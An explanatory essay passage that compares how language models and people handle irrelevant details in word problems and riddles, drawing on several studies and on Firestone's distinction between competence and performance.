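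The observation that people get distracted too refutes the premise above, but it doesn't show that models and people fail for the same reasons or to the same extent. Hickendorff gave 444 Dutch pupils, from third to sixth grade, word problems with and without an irrelevant number, such as the number of countries taking part in a cycling race. Accuracy was 48.8% without the extra number and 45.0% with it on one-step problems, and 35.6% and 32.2% on two-step problems. The difference was not statistically significant, but accuracy was lower with the extra number in every grade and for both kinds of problem, so a real effect of a few points seems likely.

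That is far less than the 17 to 65 points that 2024 models lost on irrelevant clauses, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The pupils' problem mentioned the number of countries in a race, which is less tempting to subtract than the five small kiwis in the models' problem. Hickendorff also suggests that Dutch pupils may have met an unusually wide variety of word problems at school. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for critics' mistake of measuring machines against an inflated idea of human ability, which is easy to make with GSM-Symbolic because it has no human scores.

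Fascendini and colleagues gave people and models the same questions. The nine models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while the 100 adults solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. This is good evidence that models aren't distracted in just the way people are. The weakness varies between models, though, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of all the questions correctly and usually recognised when there was no trick.

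### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) offers a way to interpret differences between human and machine performance. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge under the constraints of a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that unsupported things fall but lack the motor control to act on that knowledge. Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or choosing tasks that suit each.

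In one example, image classifiers with no "none of these" option labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would never give that answer unprompted, but when they had to choose from a short list of the classifier's labels, they chose the same label as the classifier more often than chance.

The riddle experiment favoured people, who had paper and no time limit. The models ran without their thinking modes and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. With thinking modes on, they might have noticed that the altered riddles had no trick. Until someone tests that, the experiment is better evidence of how these models respond quickly than of what they can work out.

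This reasoning could be used to excuse every failure, because anyone can suggest a hidden constraint after the fact, and a competence that never shows in behaviour explains nothing. Firestone's answer is to remove the suspected constraint and see whether the failure goes away. Some failures don't. For example, nine image networks that had learned many other visual relations remained at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and none of the constraints that Firestone considers could account for it.

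*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) found that telling Llama-2-70B-chat to ignore irrelevant sentences didn't help consistently. Accuracy rose by about 12% with random distractors and 10% with distractors on the same topic when the model first extracted the relevant parts of the problem and then solved only those. The model could evidently recognise much of the irrelevant text but did not use that ability when it solved the problem directly, which fits a limit on performance better than a lack of competence.

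Giving other models room to reason has not removed the problem. The 17 models in Akimitsu's experiment that reason by default still lost 11.4 points. In *DAGGER*, the reasoning model Qwen 3-8B had the highest accuracy of all the models tested, but distractors still lowered its accuracy by 14 to 20 points, and it used about five times as many tokens as standard models.

The library test could separate the two explanations with one more question. In a new conversation, the team would show the model the distractor version and ask which numbers matter for the answer. If the model leaves out the nine chairs but subtracts them when it solves the problem, it can identify the relevant numbers but fails to apply that distinction in its solution. If it includes them, the mistake begins with its understanding of the problem, and extra time or a calculator is unlikely to help.
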